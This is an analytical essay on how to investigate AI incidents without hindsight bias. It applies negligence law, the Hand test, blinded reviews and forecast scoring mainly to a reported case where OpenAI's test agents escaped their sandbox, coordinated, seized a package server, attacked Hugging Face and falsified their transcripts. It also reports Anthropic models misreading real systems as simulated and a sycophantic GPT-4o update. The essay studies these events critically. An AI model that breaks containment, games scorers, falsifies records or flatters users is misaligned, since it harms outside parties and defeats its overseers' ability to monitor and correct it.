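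People's other work at the time is the hardest part to recover, because hardly anyone writes it down. Rotas, ticket queues and calendars help. June 27 and July 4 were both Saturdays, and the package server failed on July 4, a national holiday. OpenAI's monitoring raised further alerts on Sunday, July 5, and Sunday, July 19, the second at about 5 a.m. in San Francisco, where the company is based. OpenAI gives no staffing figures in its report, so outsiders can't tell whether thin weekend staffing mattered.

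The record should include reassuring evidence as well as warnings. On July 6, just after OpenAI rebuilt the package server, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed. Anyone who saw those failures had some reason to think the repair had worked.

### Sorting the items

The investigator then puts each item into one of three classes: seen and understood, available but either not seen or not understood, and knowable only after the incident. If the evidence is not enough to classify an item, the item should stay unclassified.

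"Understood" is incomplete without a statement of what the person understood. A responder can know that agents are exchanging messages without realizing that the isolation between them has failed. Information should count as "available" only if someone in that role could have found it with the access, tools and time they had. A sentence in one of several million transcripts was not available in practice unless somebody had a reason to open that transcript, or a program that would have flagged it.

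A single finding may have to be split between classes because parts of it became knowable at different times. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in ExploitGym, and agents stuck on such tasks drove much of the incident. Anyone with OpenAI's earlier results could have counted the unsolved tasks. The test's creators had also warned that some tasks might be impossible, and METR cites their estimate as roughly 30–40%. That warning was public by the time agents read the creators' paper during the incident. But 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from the 198 unsolved tasks, and nobody could have known that until the board existed.

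### Local rationality

Many accident investigators start by assuming that people do what makes sense to them at the time. David Woods and Richard Cook set out this principle, called local rationality, in a 1999 chapter, *Perspectives on Human Error*. The rationality is "local" because it depends on what a person knew, what they were paying attention to and which competing goals they were trying to meet. Sidney Dekker built his manual for investigators, *The Field Guide to Human Error Investigations* (2002), around the same idea.

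On this view, an investigator who finds an action baffling has not finished investigating. "The on-call staff failed to stop the run" describes June 27 with hindsight that the staff did not have. A better account would explain why continuing looked right to them. Perhaps earlier runs of ExploitGym had set off similar alerts that turned out to be harmless. That is a guess, because OpenAI has not published the staff's reasons, an omission Mowshowitz complained about.

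Dekker also warns against taking a piece of behaviour out of context and comparing it with a rule that seems relevant in hindsight. A large organisation has so many rules that an investigator can nearly always find one that somebody broke.

The principle has a weakness. A sympathetic investigator can invent a sensible reason for almost anything, so the explanation has to be one that evidence could refute. If the messages from June 27 showed that a manager overruled a responder who wanted to stop the run, the explanation about harmless alerts would be wrong. As with blameless postmortems, explaining a decision does not excuse it.

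### OpenAI's warning signs

The entries below come almost entirely from OpenAI's own account. METR's investigation covered June 26 to July 13, used almost no data from before July 7, and excluded OpenAI's handling of the incident.

| Date | What happened | Who saw it and what they did | Classification | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An agent used the message board, and agents reached the internet without permission | An internal team observed both | Seen by that team. Nothing public shows how well the team understood it | Which team, the exact date, what it did and whom it told |
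| June 27 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual network activity | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and identified the message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop | Seen, and the basic facts understood. How serious the staff thought it was is unclear | The reasons for the advice, and whether anyone knew of the May observation |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity brought down the package server | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control. They took the server offline and revoked credentials | The compromise was seen and understood. The importance of the message board was available but not understood by the leaders of the response | Whether the June 27 responders took part |
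| July 7 | Cybersecurity evaluations restarted after repairs | OpenAI does not name who decided this | The known weaknesses were seen and understood. The particular weakness that agents used next was probably knowable only afterwards | What the people who approved the restart had read |
| July 19 | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving internal credentials | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs. They found the link to Hugging Face the next day | Seen on July 19, and its connection with Hugging Face understood on July 20 | How the responders ranked this alert against others |

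The entries for June 27 and July 5 are the hardest to reconcile. Responders identified the message board on June 27. OpenAI writes that eight days later, the board's existence and the significance of the agents' communication "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". Either nobody told the leaders, or somebody told them and they did not understand what it meant. OpenAI says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs.

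OpenAI's two documents give different dates for the server's repair. According to the technical report, the rebuilt server was online early on July 6 and evaluations resumed on July 7. The companion post lists the rebuild under July 8, although it also says that evaluations restarted after the rebuild. Combining the report's restart date with the post's rebuild date would wrongly suggest that staff restarted the evaluations before repairing the server. The post's entry probably describes the situation as of July 8, but an investigator should check it against the server's logs.

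An account of July 19 should also distinguish what OpenAI detected from what it discovered while investigating. Hugging Face had announced its break-in on July 16, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the break-in affected OpenAI's data. People at OpenAI therefore knew of the attack, and OpenAI's servers held records of its own agents carrying it out, but nobody had connected the two. The July 19 alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's internal systems, which was separate from the chain of events that led to Hugging Face. OpenAI discovered that its agents were responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion while investigating that alert.

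OpenAI's timeline of technical events doesn't include the important emails in which two employees warned executives about poor monitoring. The executives' reply shows that they had seen the warning and had a competing goal, which was to release the models on time. According to the New York Times investigation, reprinted by Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), the employees said the company then added no security measures. The emails are one of the few items for which outsiders know what else the decision makers were considering. The Times dates the emails only to "months before" the incident, and the published extracts don't show whether the employees were thinking of an escape from a test environment.

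Older and broader warnings deserve less weight. Some staff had raised concerns about OpenAI's security practices before it launched ChatGPT in late 2022, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Those concerns may be evidence of the company's habits, but they are weak evidence of what anyone knew about these agents in June. Reporters also look for such warnings after a disaster, and have much less reason to look for people who said everything was fine.

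Sorting the items also makes imprecise summaries easier to spot. Axios, in *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), reported that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" the signs. This phrase combines signs that nobody noticed with signs that somebody noticed but the company didn't act on. The June 27 alert can only be the second kind, since staff investigated it within the company's normal process. Whether the signs together made the incident foreseeable is a separate question.

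### Old transcripts and new detectors

After the incident, OpenAI searched millions of old training and evaluation runs. It found that complex cheating and serious unauthorised communication had both become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model behind the attack. Nobody had a chart of these increases at the time, although on a chart they look like weeks of warning. OpenAI writes that it had improved its monitor's recall (the share of real cases it catches) for these behaviours "using the hindsight of our investigation".

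For a finding of this kind, the record also needs a third date, which is when a detector that could find it first existed. OpenAI already monitored chains of thought before July, but it concentrated on its staff's use of coding agents rather than on research runs. If that older monitor would have flagged the cheating, the evidence was available and OpenAI missed it because of where it chose to look. If only the improved monitor could find the cheating, the finding was knowable only afterwards. OpenAI reports no results for the older monitor on these runs, so the trend belongs among the unclassified items.

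Anthropic's searches show how much depends on what the detector looks for. In its widest search, Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The first stage flagged 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and nothing else as severe. The first stage flagged more than a million transcripts for each of those runs, far too many for people to have read.

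A narrower search was much easier. Anthropic began reviewing its cybersecurity evaluations on July 23 and had identified the first three incidents by the next day. It was looking for internet access in runs that should have had none, which takes no new kind of detector. Neither Anthropic nor its partner knew of the misconfiguration until then, but the evidence had been in the transcripts since April. "Available but not seen" is a fair classification, although Anthropic knew from OpenAI's disclosure what to look for. Even this search missed a batch of transcripts that included the fourth incident, from January, so a later search that finds nothing is weak evidence that nothing happened.

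### Chains of thought as testimony

In July, Anthropic explained its models' conduct much as Woods and Cook might explain a control-room operator's. Anthropic said the models believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems were simulated, because they had been wrongly told that they had no internet access. It withdrew this explanation in September, and its reasons show why an investigator should treat a chain of thought as witness testimony, which may or may not be true.

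Anthropic looked most closely at Claude Mythos 5, the model that published a malicious software package. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the results it had received during the incident, one at a time and without the surrounding context. They asked whether each result came from a real or a simulated system, and the copies judged 79% of the results to be real. In its chain of thought during the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. It described the results as part of a simulation 72% of the time and did not address whether they were real 27% of the time.

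Anthropic concluded only that the model read the evidence with a bias towards carrying on, and found no sign that it was aware of misleading anyone. This comparison doesn't show that the model secretly knew the truth, because the copies had a direct question to answer, while the original was busy with a task and nobody had asked it anything. Human reviewers have the same advantage as the copies when someone hands them a single alert and asks whether it looks like a break-in.

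The model's answers to questions were also unreliable. Anthropic paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. The model acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers shortly after it committed to publishing the package, but the figure was close to zero by the time it published. In a separate comparison, the rate rose from 13% to 27% when the researchers described the question as a private note that the operators would not read. When the model admitted a possible harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it took the admission back in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled down what it was doing in only 7%. Anthropic found further reason to doubt its July account through resampling, which means restarting the model many times from a point in the incident.

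The phrase "Claude believed" also hid differences between the models. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise covered it. The internal research model spent a long time testing whether its internet connection was real and reached the wrong answer. Mythos 5 never tested this systematically. Investigators can usefully check what a model writes against what it tests, because a model that is really unsure whether its target is real has a reason to find out.

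An entry in a dated record should give the model's words and the action that followed. Mythos 5 wrote at one step that a sign-up page "smells like the REAL internet", and at the next that it was fairly confident it was in a simulation. An investigator can defend an entry that reports those statements whatever later experiments find, but later experiments could undermine one that says "the model believed it was in a simulation". Anthropic still trusts chains of thought and follow-up answers more than its other methods, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. That seems reasonable as long as other evidence supports what the model wrote.

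### Records that agents tried to falsify

Action logs can be falsified, even if they seem more solid than reasoning. OpenAI's agents had a motive to change theirs because they wrongly believed that ExploitGym's automated scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating. METR found that at least 20% of the agents in its dataset were clearly interested in tampering. At least 96 of its roughly 1,300 transcripts, which METR reports as 7%, contain falsified records of what agents did.

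The falsified entries that METR found were easy to spot, but METR does not rule out subtler ones. Some agents also tried to delete or rewrite existing parts of their transcripts. METR saw none succeed but cannot rule out that some did. The agents' reasoning suggests that they wanted to fool the scorer rather than people, but that reasoning is also the agents' own account and may be unreliable.

OpenAI observed no attempt that affected the logs its graders and monitors see, perhaps because those logs were a different copy from the one METR received. An investigator could check this by comparing one of the 96 transcripts with the monitors' version of the same run. Neither organisation has published such a comparison, so the safest course is to accept that falsification occurred and treat its extent as unknown.

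Most of METR's transcripts lack a small part of the agent's activity, and none gives a time for each action, so METR had to reconstruct the times. Errors in those times could affect any entry that depends on which of two agents acted first. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, although agents running that model had joined the attack. METR noticed that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so METR warns that its own account may be too charitable.

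For each log, an investigator should note which system produced it and whether the agents could have written to that system. The best check is to compare it with records kept by another organization. Besides the matching credentials, Hugging Face's investigators had independently found the name of OpenAI's package server and the outside account where the agents stored files. To fake that link, the agents would have had to plant matching traces in both companies' records.

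## Judging whether the incident was foreseeable

OpenAI attributed the attack on Hugging Face to a rare combination of events, but Nguyen and colleagues wrote that the agents' escapes were "not unforeseeable". Both could be right, because they may be describing different events. The exact chain of events in July was certainly rare, but agents may still have been fairly likely to break out of a hacking test in some way.

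### Five questions behind the word

To decide whether a competent person should have acted on a risk, a reviewer has to settle which event the claim is about, who should have foreseen it, from what information, how probable the event was, and how burdensome it would have been to act on the risk. Reviewers who agree on the facts can still disagree about foreseeability because they answered one of these questions differently.

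Whether an incident was foreseeable depends most on how the event is described. Nobody could have foreseen an event described as "about 700 agents attack Hugging Face to find out how a test's scorer works". "Something goes wrong with an AI model" was easy to foresee, but is too vague to be useful. A good description is one that somebody could have written beforehand and used to decide what to do. "Agents in a hacking test reach the internet and attack an outside system" meets this standard, because somebody who foresaw it could have responded by checking the test's isolation and watching its network traffic.

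Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, in *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, call the attack the first known case in which an AI system, against its developer's intentions, chose a target and attacked it from start to finish. They compare it with two earlier cases. In a Chinese espionage campaign of November 2025, Claude did most of the work, but people directed it. Claude Mythos Preview once broke out of a sandbox, but a simulated user had told it to, and it did not go on to hack anyone outside. The July attack combined problems that were already known. A safety team should be able to imagine two known problems happening together, so the lack of a precedent is a fairly weak defence.

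Different people at OpenAI could also foresee different things. A responder on June 27 could judge whether one run looked dangerous and advise stopping it. The executives who received the two employees' emails could judge whether the company was monitoring its tests well enough, and could have paid for more monitoring. It would be unfair to blame the responder for insufficient monitoring or to excuse the executives because they never saw the alert.

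Whether an incident was foreseeable depends partly on what a competent person would have found out by investigating. Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that people cannot instinctively predict harmful AI behaviour, because it often differs from human behaviour in unexpected ways. Foresight therefore depends on testing, and Rane thinks developers are best placed to test but currently have the least incentive to do it. If a company could call a harm unforeseeable because it never looked for it, the company would have a reason not to look.

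How hard a company should look for problems depends on how much effort and risk the search involves. Anthropic found its first three incidents within a day of starting to search its transcripts, so an earlier search would have taken little effort. The Hugging Face case fits Rane's argument less well, because OpenAI was running ExploitGym to find out what its models could do, and this due diligence was itself the dangerous activity.

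Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, write that it is hard to imagine that OpenAI expected its agents to escape. That is probably true, but people normally "expect" only what they think more likely than not, and they often guard against much less likely things. Homeowners, for example, buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. Arnold and Llerena also ask, more usefully, whether OpenAI had seen similar incidents that should have alerted it.

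### Foreseeability in negligence law

Courts have been judging foreseeability for much longer than AI companies have. In the United States, everyone has a duty to take reasonable care not to injure other people or damage their property, and someone who breaks this duty and causes harm may have to pay for it. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company owes this duty to everyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. If a court finds an injury unforeseeable, the company usually does not have to pay.

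Courts tend to describe the event broadly. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the central question is often whether reasonable actors should have anticipated the category of risk and taken proportionate steps against it, even if nobody could have predicted the exact outcome. On this approach, the fact that nobody foresaw an attack on Hugging Face specifically would not help OpenAI much.

A company also cannot always defend itself by showing that its competitors did the same. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) notes that American courts judge negligence by reasonable practice, not just common practice. The classic example is a 1932 case about two tugboats that lost their barges in a storm. The tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast. Most tug owners did not supply radios, but the court still held the owners of these tugs liable. If every AI company ran its hacking tests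 with little monitoring in 2026, a court could still find them all negligent.

Postmortem writers should be careful about borrowing a court's verdict on foreseeability. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "a somewhat nebulous and pliable concept", and say that courts sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because making the defendant pay would seem unfair or undesirable. Such a verdict reflects a decision about who should pay, and is weak evidence of how likely the harm looked beforehand. Under strict liability, defendants are liable even for harm they took every care to avoid. This rule covers abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it could conceivably cover frontier AI development, though courts are reluctant to add new activities.

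Lawyers are also prone to hindsight. Mondaq's *When AI Becomes the Hacker* argues that OpenAI's conduct begins to look like a failure to take reasonable care, because the company chose to switch off safeguards and run models with offensive abilities in an environment that, "as it turned out, was not adequately contained". OpenAI chose to switch off safeguards before the incident, so that choice is fair evidence. But people learned from the incident that the containment was inadequate. To show negligence, a lawyer would need evidence that OpenAI's staff had reason to doubt the containment before July 8.

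In September, a public interest law group called LASST filed a lawsuit against OpenAI that alleges much more than foreseeability. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports that LASST accuses OpenAI's employees or officers of causing the unauthorised access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Negligence requires neither, because a person can be negligent by failing to notice what a careful person would have noticed. Lotz also mentions a recent California law that stops defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Defendants can still argue under this law that the harm was unforeseeable.

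### The Hand test

In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand put the idea of reasonable care into a formula. In *United States v. Carroll Towing*, a barge had broken loose in New York harbour and sunk while the man in charge of it was ashore. Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have kept someone aboard. He reasoned that this depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the loss L if it did, and the burden B of the precaution. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

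B < P × L.

The harbour was busy with wartime traffic, which made an accident more likely, and Hand concluded that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours. Judges seldom give juries the formula, and usually tell them to ask what a reasonably careful person would have done. But the formula is useful for postmortems because a reviewer who applies it must state how probable the harm was and how burdensome it would have been to act.

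Here is an example with invented numbers. A company's test environments produce 400 alerts a month, and 2 of them concern something serious. A program sorts the alerts and flags 90% of the serious ones and 5% of the harmless ones. In an average month the results are:

| | Serious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1.8 | 19.9 | 21.7 |
| Not flagged | 0.2 | 378.1 | 378.3 |
| All alerts | 2 | 398 | 400 |

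About 8% of flags are correct (1.8 out of 21.7). There are 199 harmless alerts for each serious one, so the 5% of harmless alerts that are wrongly flagged outnumber the serious ones that the program catches. Many people find this surprising because a 5% false-alarm rate sounds low.

Suppose that stopping a run costs $50,000 and a serious incident costs $5 million. If staff ignore a flag, the expected loss is 8.3% of $5 million, or about $415,000. This is roughly eight times the cost of stopping, so they should stop the run, even though eleven out of twelve flagged runs are harmless. The break-even probability is $50,000 divided by $5 million, or 1%. An alert that the program has not flagged has about a 0.05% chance of being serious, so staff should let that run continue.

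Letting a flagged run continue is therefore a mistake, though it usually turns out fine. If staff ignore ten flags in a row, there is a 42% chance that all ten were harmless, and by then staff may feel quite confident in their judgement. When something does go wrong, critics will probably say that staff should have known. Staff could not have known, because a serious incident was still improbable at 8%, but they should have stopped the run anyway. A company that calls an incident unlikely has addressed only P, and still has to show that P × L was smaller than B.

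The calculation assumes that stopping a run prevents the whole loss. If it prevents the loss in only one serious case out of five, the benefit falls to about $83,000, which still exceeds the cost. If it prevents the loss in fewer than about one in eight, stopping is not worthwhile. Staff may also have cheaper options, such as pausing the run for an hour while someone reads the transcripts, which might cost $2,000. They would then stop the run for good only if the chance of something serious still looked higher than 1%.

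A company has less reason to stop a test when others would bear most of the loss. Suppose $4.5 million of the $5 million loss falls on another company. The company running the test then expects to lose only about $41,500 of its own money by ignoring a flag, which is less than the $50,000 it would spend on stopping, so it will let the run continue if it considers only its own losses. The Hand test counts everyone's losses, and negligence law exists partly to make companies do the same. LASST makes a similar point when it accuses OpenAI of "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making".

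The test gives much less guidance for extreme risks. If the possible loss is $5 billion, a $50,000 precaution breaks even at a probability of 0.001%, and nobody can reliably tell a risk of 0.001% from one ten times larger or smaller.

Some companies may also be afraid to write such calculations down. Marcus predicts that the employees' emails will be the main exhibit against OpenAI if anyone sues, and compares the case to that of the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car notorious for fuel-tank fires. Much of the anger at Ford was about a document that weighed the cost of a safety improvement against a dollar value for the lives it would save. But a company that avoids written estimates also gives up its best evidence that a decision was reasonable at the time.

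### A blinded review

Since warning reviewers about hindsight does little good, it is better to ask people who do not know how the incident ended. A company or an outside investigator could do this as follows:

1. A coordinator, who will not judge the case, picks the decision under review and collects everything the decision makers had in front of them at that moment, including reassuring evidence and the cost of each option. Nothing from a later date goes in.
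2. The coordinator adds comparable decisions that ended well, chosen by a rule fixed in advance. For June 27, the rule might be "every alert in the past six months that staff investigated before letting the run continue".
3. All the cases get the same format and similar length, without names, dates or other details that would give a case away.
4. Reviewers who have done this kind of work read the cases separately. For each one, they write down the probability of serious harm within a set period and what they would do, such as continue, watch more closely, pause or stop.
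5. The coordinator locks the answers and only then tells the reviewers what happened. They also say whether they recognised any of the cases.

The comparison cases make the answers meaningful. Suppose twelve reviewers each judge ten decisions, and nine reviewers would have stopped the run that led to the incident. If on average only two would have stopped each of the other runs, the record contained a real warning, and the staff probably should have acted on it. If nine would also have stopped each of the other runs, this decision was no worse than the company's usual ones. The reviewers may be more cautious than the company, or the company's normal practice may be too lax, as the tug owners' was.

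Asking reviewers for both a probability and an action helps show why they disagree. Suppose stopping a run is the better choice when the risk exceeds 1%. A reviewer who puts the risk at 3% and would still continue saw the danger but did not think it justified stopping, while one who puts it at 0.1% did not see the danger. A company that collected these answers from its own staff would learn whether it needs better rules for stopping runs or better training in reading alerts.

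Several things can bias the exercise. One bad case in ten is far more than the 2 in 400 of the invented example, so reviewers who guess how the coordinator built the set will be too suspicious. The coordinator should tell them the normal rate of serious alerts. Reviewers also face no consequences for saying "stop", and they have a quiet afternoon for a decision that someone else made on a weekend between other tasks. A time limit would make the comparison fairer. A company could also easily choose comparison cases that make its staff look good, which is a good reason to let an outsider write the rule for choosing them.

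The method works best for near misses and minor incidents, which few people outside the company know about. A company could also run it routinely on a sample of alerts, before anyone knows which ones matter.

### Using earlier predictions fairly

People whose predictions failed keep quiet after an incident, so we hear mainly from those who predicted it. Marcus wrote that the OpenAI affair was "exactly the nightmare I have been warning about for the last three years". He may well deserve credit for that, but a responder can't use a warning that has stood for three years to decide whether to stop a particular run in June.

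The value of a warning depends on how often the same source warns when nothing happens. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious incident in a given quarter is 5%. One critic warns before 90% of the quarters with an incident and 80% of the quarters without one, so a warning from this critic raises the chance only to 5.6%. Another critic warns before 60% of the quarters with an incident and 10% of the quarters without one. This critic misses far more incidents, but a warning from them raises the chance to 24%.

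An investigator who wants to use old predictions should first choose the sources and the period, then collect every forecast those sources made in that period, including the reassuring ones. To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a description of the event, a probability and a deadline. Many will be too vague, and the investigator should count these as well.

Ajeya Cotra, who later worked on METR's investigation of the attack, has shown how to do this. In January 2026 she published ten forecasts about what AI would be able to do by the end of the year, giving five a probability of about 80% and five about 20%. She reviewed all ten that August in *Hurtling through 2026* (2026). AI systems had clearly solved the hardest problem at that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, as she had thought likely. They were nowhere near organising a wedding for 100 guests, which she had thought unlikely.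 She could not tell whether they could organise a child's birthday party. She had given AI only a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics journal, and decided that this had come true "in spirit", although her wording left room for doubt. Overall, she thought milestones were arriving 30–50% faster than she had predicted. Readers could not have judged how far to trust her next forecast if she had reported only the olympiad result.

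### Who foresaw the Hugging Face attack?

A week after OpenAI's disclosure, Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, wrote in *Fortune* that it was "an open secret among AI developers" that people had long expected an incident like this. She is well placed to know what developers say in private, but she did not cite any forecast from before the attack, and "an incident like this" could cover almost anything from a minor sandbox escape to a catastrophe. Toner added that the best scientists still do not know how to prevent such incidents. That does not by itself excuse OpenAI, because a company can always delay a test or run it on machines with no outside connection, and the Hand test counts both as precautions.

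The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, made the boldest claim in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, published on August 6, 2026. In April and June 2025, IST had run exercises in which participants dealt with a loss of control at an AI company, and it concluded that monitoring lagged well behind what models could do. In February 2026 it published a scale of warning levels that runs from normal operation to a fundamental loss of control, and in August it placed the recent incidents at Level 2. The finding about monitoring was a good warning. But the scale has a level for every possible outcome, so no incident could have proved it wrong. IST doesn't cite any probability or date it gave beforehand for an incident of this kind, so the "knew" in its title is much too strong.

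IST partly answers Arnold and Llerena's question about earlier incidents. It describes another OpenAI case, in which an internal model spent about an hour finding a way out of its sandbox so that it could post its work publicly, although its instructions allowed it to post only on an internal channel. IST does not give the date. The case is strong evidence that people at OpenAI could have foreseen an escape if it happened before July 8, but no evidence of that if it happened later.

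METR's risk report of May 2026 is the best of the forecasts, mainly because it came out about seven weeks before the agents reached the internet on July 8. METR had studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible "in the coming months".

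METR also found that agents facing hard tasks "routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions" to complete them or appear to, which is closer to what happened in July. Its examples of overreach included breaking out of sandboxes and using exploits to reach the internet. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents. OpenAI then gave its agents a set of hacking tasks, many of which its models had never solved, with some safeguards off. Anyone who had read METR's findings and knew about the test had good reason to expect overreach.

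METR's report also contained reassuring findings that are easy to overlook in hindsight. Agents were much worse at stealth and strategic judgement than at engineering. They could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from a company that was actively investigating, or kept it running if the company made a determined effort to shut it down. METR gave no probability for an attack on an outside company. Someone at OpenAI who read the whole report in June could reasonably have concluded that agents would try to cheat and that staff would catch them.

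Cotra's surprise shows that much of the incident was hard to imagine even after it happened. When she joined the investigation, she knew that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, but she assumed that a few agents had escaped separately to steal the test's answers. She did not expect that about 1,200 agents had worked together, that some had given up their own chances of success to help the group, or that agents had tried to alter their own transcripts. In January she had forecast a 0.5% chance that humans would irrecoverably lose control of AI in 2026, but she had not considered a smaller escape.

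| Source | Date | Event | Probability or deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Merwe and colleagues | May 2024 | A worm that a model wrote during a test escapes and spreads | None, as it was a hypothetical legal case |
| METR | May 2026 | Small rogue deployments, and overreach on hard tasks | "Plausibly", with sturdier deployments more plausible within months |
| Toner | July 28, 2026 | "An incident like this" | None |
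| IST | August 6, 2026 | Loss of control at an AI company | None |
| Cotra | August 2026 | The scale, cooperation and motives of the agents | None, as she had not expected them |

Van der Merwe and colleagues also deserve some credit for their 2024 hypothetical, in which researchers ask a model to write a computer worm, and the worm gets through a gap in the company's containment and damages millions of machines. They used it to illustrate careless development and did not say how likely it was. Nobody at OpenAI asked for an attack on a real company, but the gap in the containment is the same.

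Nguyen and colleagues argue for foreseeability mostly from OpenAI's own alerts and its decision to loosen its rules for some tests, which are the right kind of evidence. But they also cite a talk that OpenAI's researchers gave at the Black Hat security conference in August, warning that attackers would soon use groups of agents on purpose. The talk came after the attack, so it cannot show what anyone knew in June.

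On the public evidence, OpenAI could have foreseen this kind of event by early July at the latest, but not the particular attack. The decision to restart the evaluations on July 7 looks harder to defend than the advice of June 27. By July 7, responders knew that agents had taken administrator control of an internal server, which made another escape seem much more likely than it had in June. Waiting a few more days would have delayed some test results. However, the repaired server had just withstood three attempts to escape through it, and OpenAI has not published what harm a delay would have done or what the people who approved the restart had read. Either piece of information could change this judgment.

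### A released product: the GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on April 28 and explained the decision to release it in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

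Before the release, the update had done well in OpenAI's automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried it and OpenAI compared their reactions with those of users on the old version. But some of the expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favourable numbers and released the update. It later called this "the wrong call" and wrote that the testers "were hinting at something important". The blogger Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust the numbers over the testers.

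All of these verdicts come from people who knew the outcome. The testers' earlier remarks were much less clear. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some testers were more concerned about a change in tone and style. To judge how informative their doubts were, a reviewer would need to know how often testers had said similar things about updates that turned out well. OpenAI released five major updates of this kind to GPT-4o in about a year, so a blinded review could mix the testers' notes and test results from all five. If testers thought every update felt slightly off, the remark was almost useless as a warning.

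The favourable numbers were also weaker evidence than they looked, and OpenAI could have known this. People tend to like flattery, so a sycophantic model should do well in a test of whether users like it. Good ratings were therefore likely whether or not the update had this fault. The update also added a training signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI says can favour more agreeable answers. Anthropic researchers had reported in 2023 that people sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a correct one.

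Whether the failure was foreseeable depends on which decision the reviewer is judging. The people who approved the release had several good results and a vague doubt, and many competent people would probably have approved it too. Under the Hand test, though, even a vague doubt may justify a precaution that imposes little burden. Holding back a routine update for a week to find out what the testers had noticed would have been a small burden for OpenAI, while a bad update could affect a huge number of users, some of whom relied on ChatGPT for personal advice.

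OpenAI's earlier decision to release updates without testing for sycophancy is much harder to defend. Its staff had discussed the risk in GPT-4o "for a while", and its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Its researchers were working on related problems, but their work had not become part of the release process. OpenAI also had reason to think the new training signal made sycophancy more likely, and could have tested for it with fairly little effort. It began adding such tests after withdrawing the update.

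OpenAI also promised to block releases because of testers' doubts, even when the metrics look good. One bad release is not enough to show that this rule is sensible, though it may be. If testers have doubts about four good updates for every bad one, the company will delay four good updates for each bad one it stops. Those delays are probably worth accepting for most updates, but OpenAI would have to count the false alarms to find out.

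## Tracing causes without stopping at a single root cause

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update combined several changes. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation that these "had looked beneficial individually" but may have made the model sycophantic in combination. Naming any one change as the root cause would be misleading, because each might have been harmless without the others.

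Root-cause analysis is a family of methods for tracing an incident back to one or a few underlying causes. Aviation and nuclear power used it for decades before hospitals adopted it in the 1990s, and regulators now expect it from AI companies. In 2025, a draft of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asked companies for a "root cause analysis" of serious incidents, but Ezell and colleagues noted that the EU had not explained how to do one. Most of the evidence on how well these methods work comes from hospitals.

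### The five whys

The simplest method is the five whys, which Taiichi Ohno made central to Toyota's production system. The investigator writes down the problem, asks why it happened, asks why that happened, and continues for about five rounds. The team treats the last answer as the root cause and fixes it.

Here is an invented example. An online shop uses an AI agent to answer customers' emails, and one day the agent sends a customer the order history of someone else with the same name. An analyst asks:

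1. Why did the customer receive someone else's data? The agent opened the wrong account.
2. Why did it open the wrong account? It searched by name and took the first result.
3. Why could it search by name alone? The search tool does not require an order number.
4. Why not? Engineers built the tool for human staff, who checked order numbers out of habit.
5. Why did nobody change it for the agent? The shop doesn't review old tools before giving agents access to them.

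This analyst concludes that the root cause is the lack of a review. A colleague with the same facts starts from the shop's privacy filter, which is supposed to check outgoing messages:

1. Why did the message reach the customer? The filter did not stop it.
2. Why not? Staff had switched the filter off that afternoon.
3. Why? It was slowing down replies.
4. Why did that matter? The team had to answer 95% of messages within a minute.
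5. Why? Managers had set that target without asking how it would affect privacy checks.

The colleague concludes that the root cause is a management target. Both analysts got their facts right, but they answered the first question differently. Each later question was only about the previous answer, so neither had a reason to look for what the other found. Each could also have stopped at a different point. The first analyst could have stopped at the third answer and made order numbers compulsory, or gone on to ask why the shop doesn't review its tools and blamed its budget.

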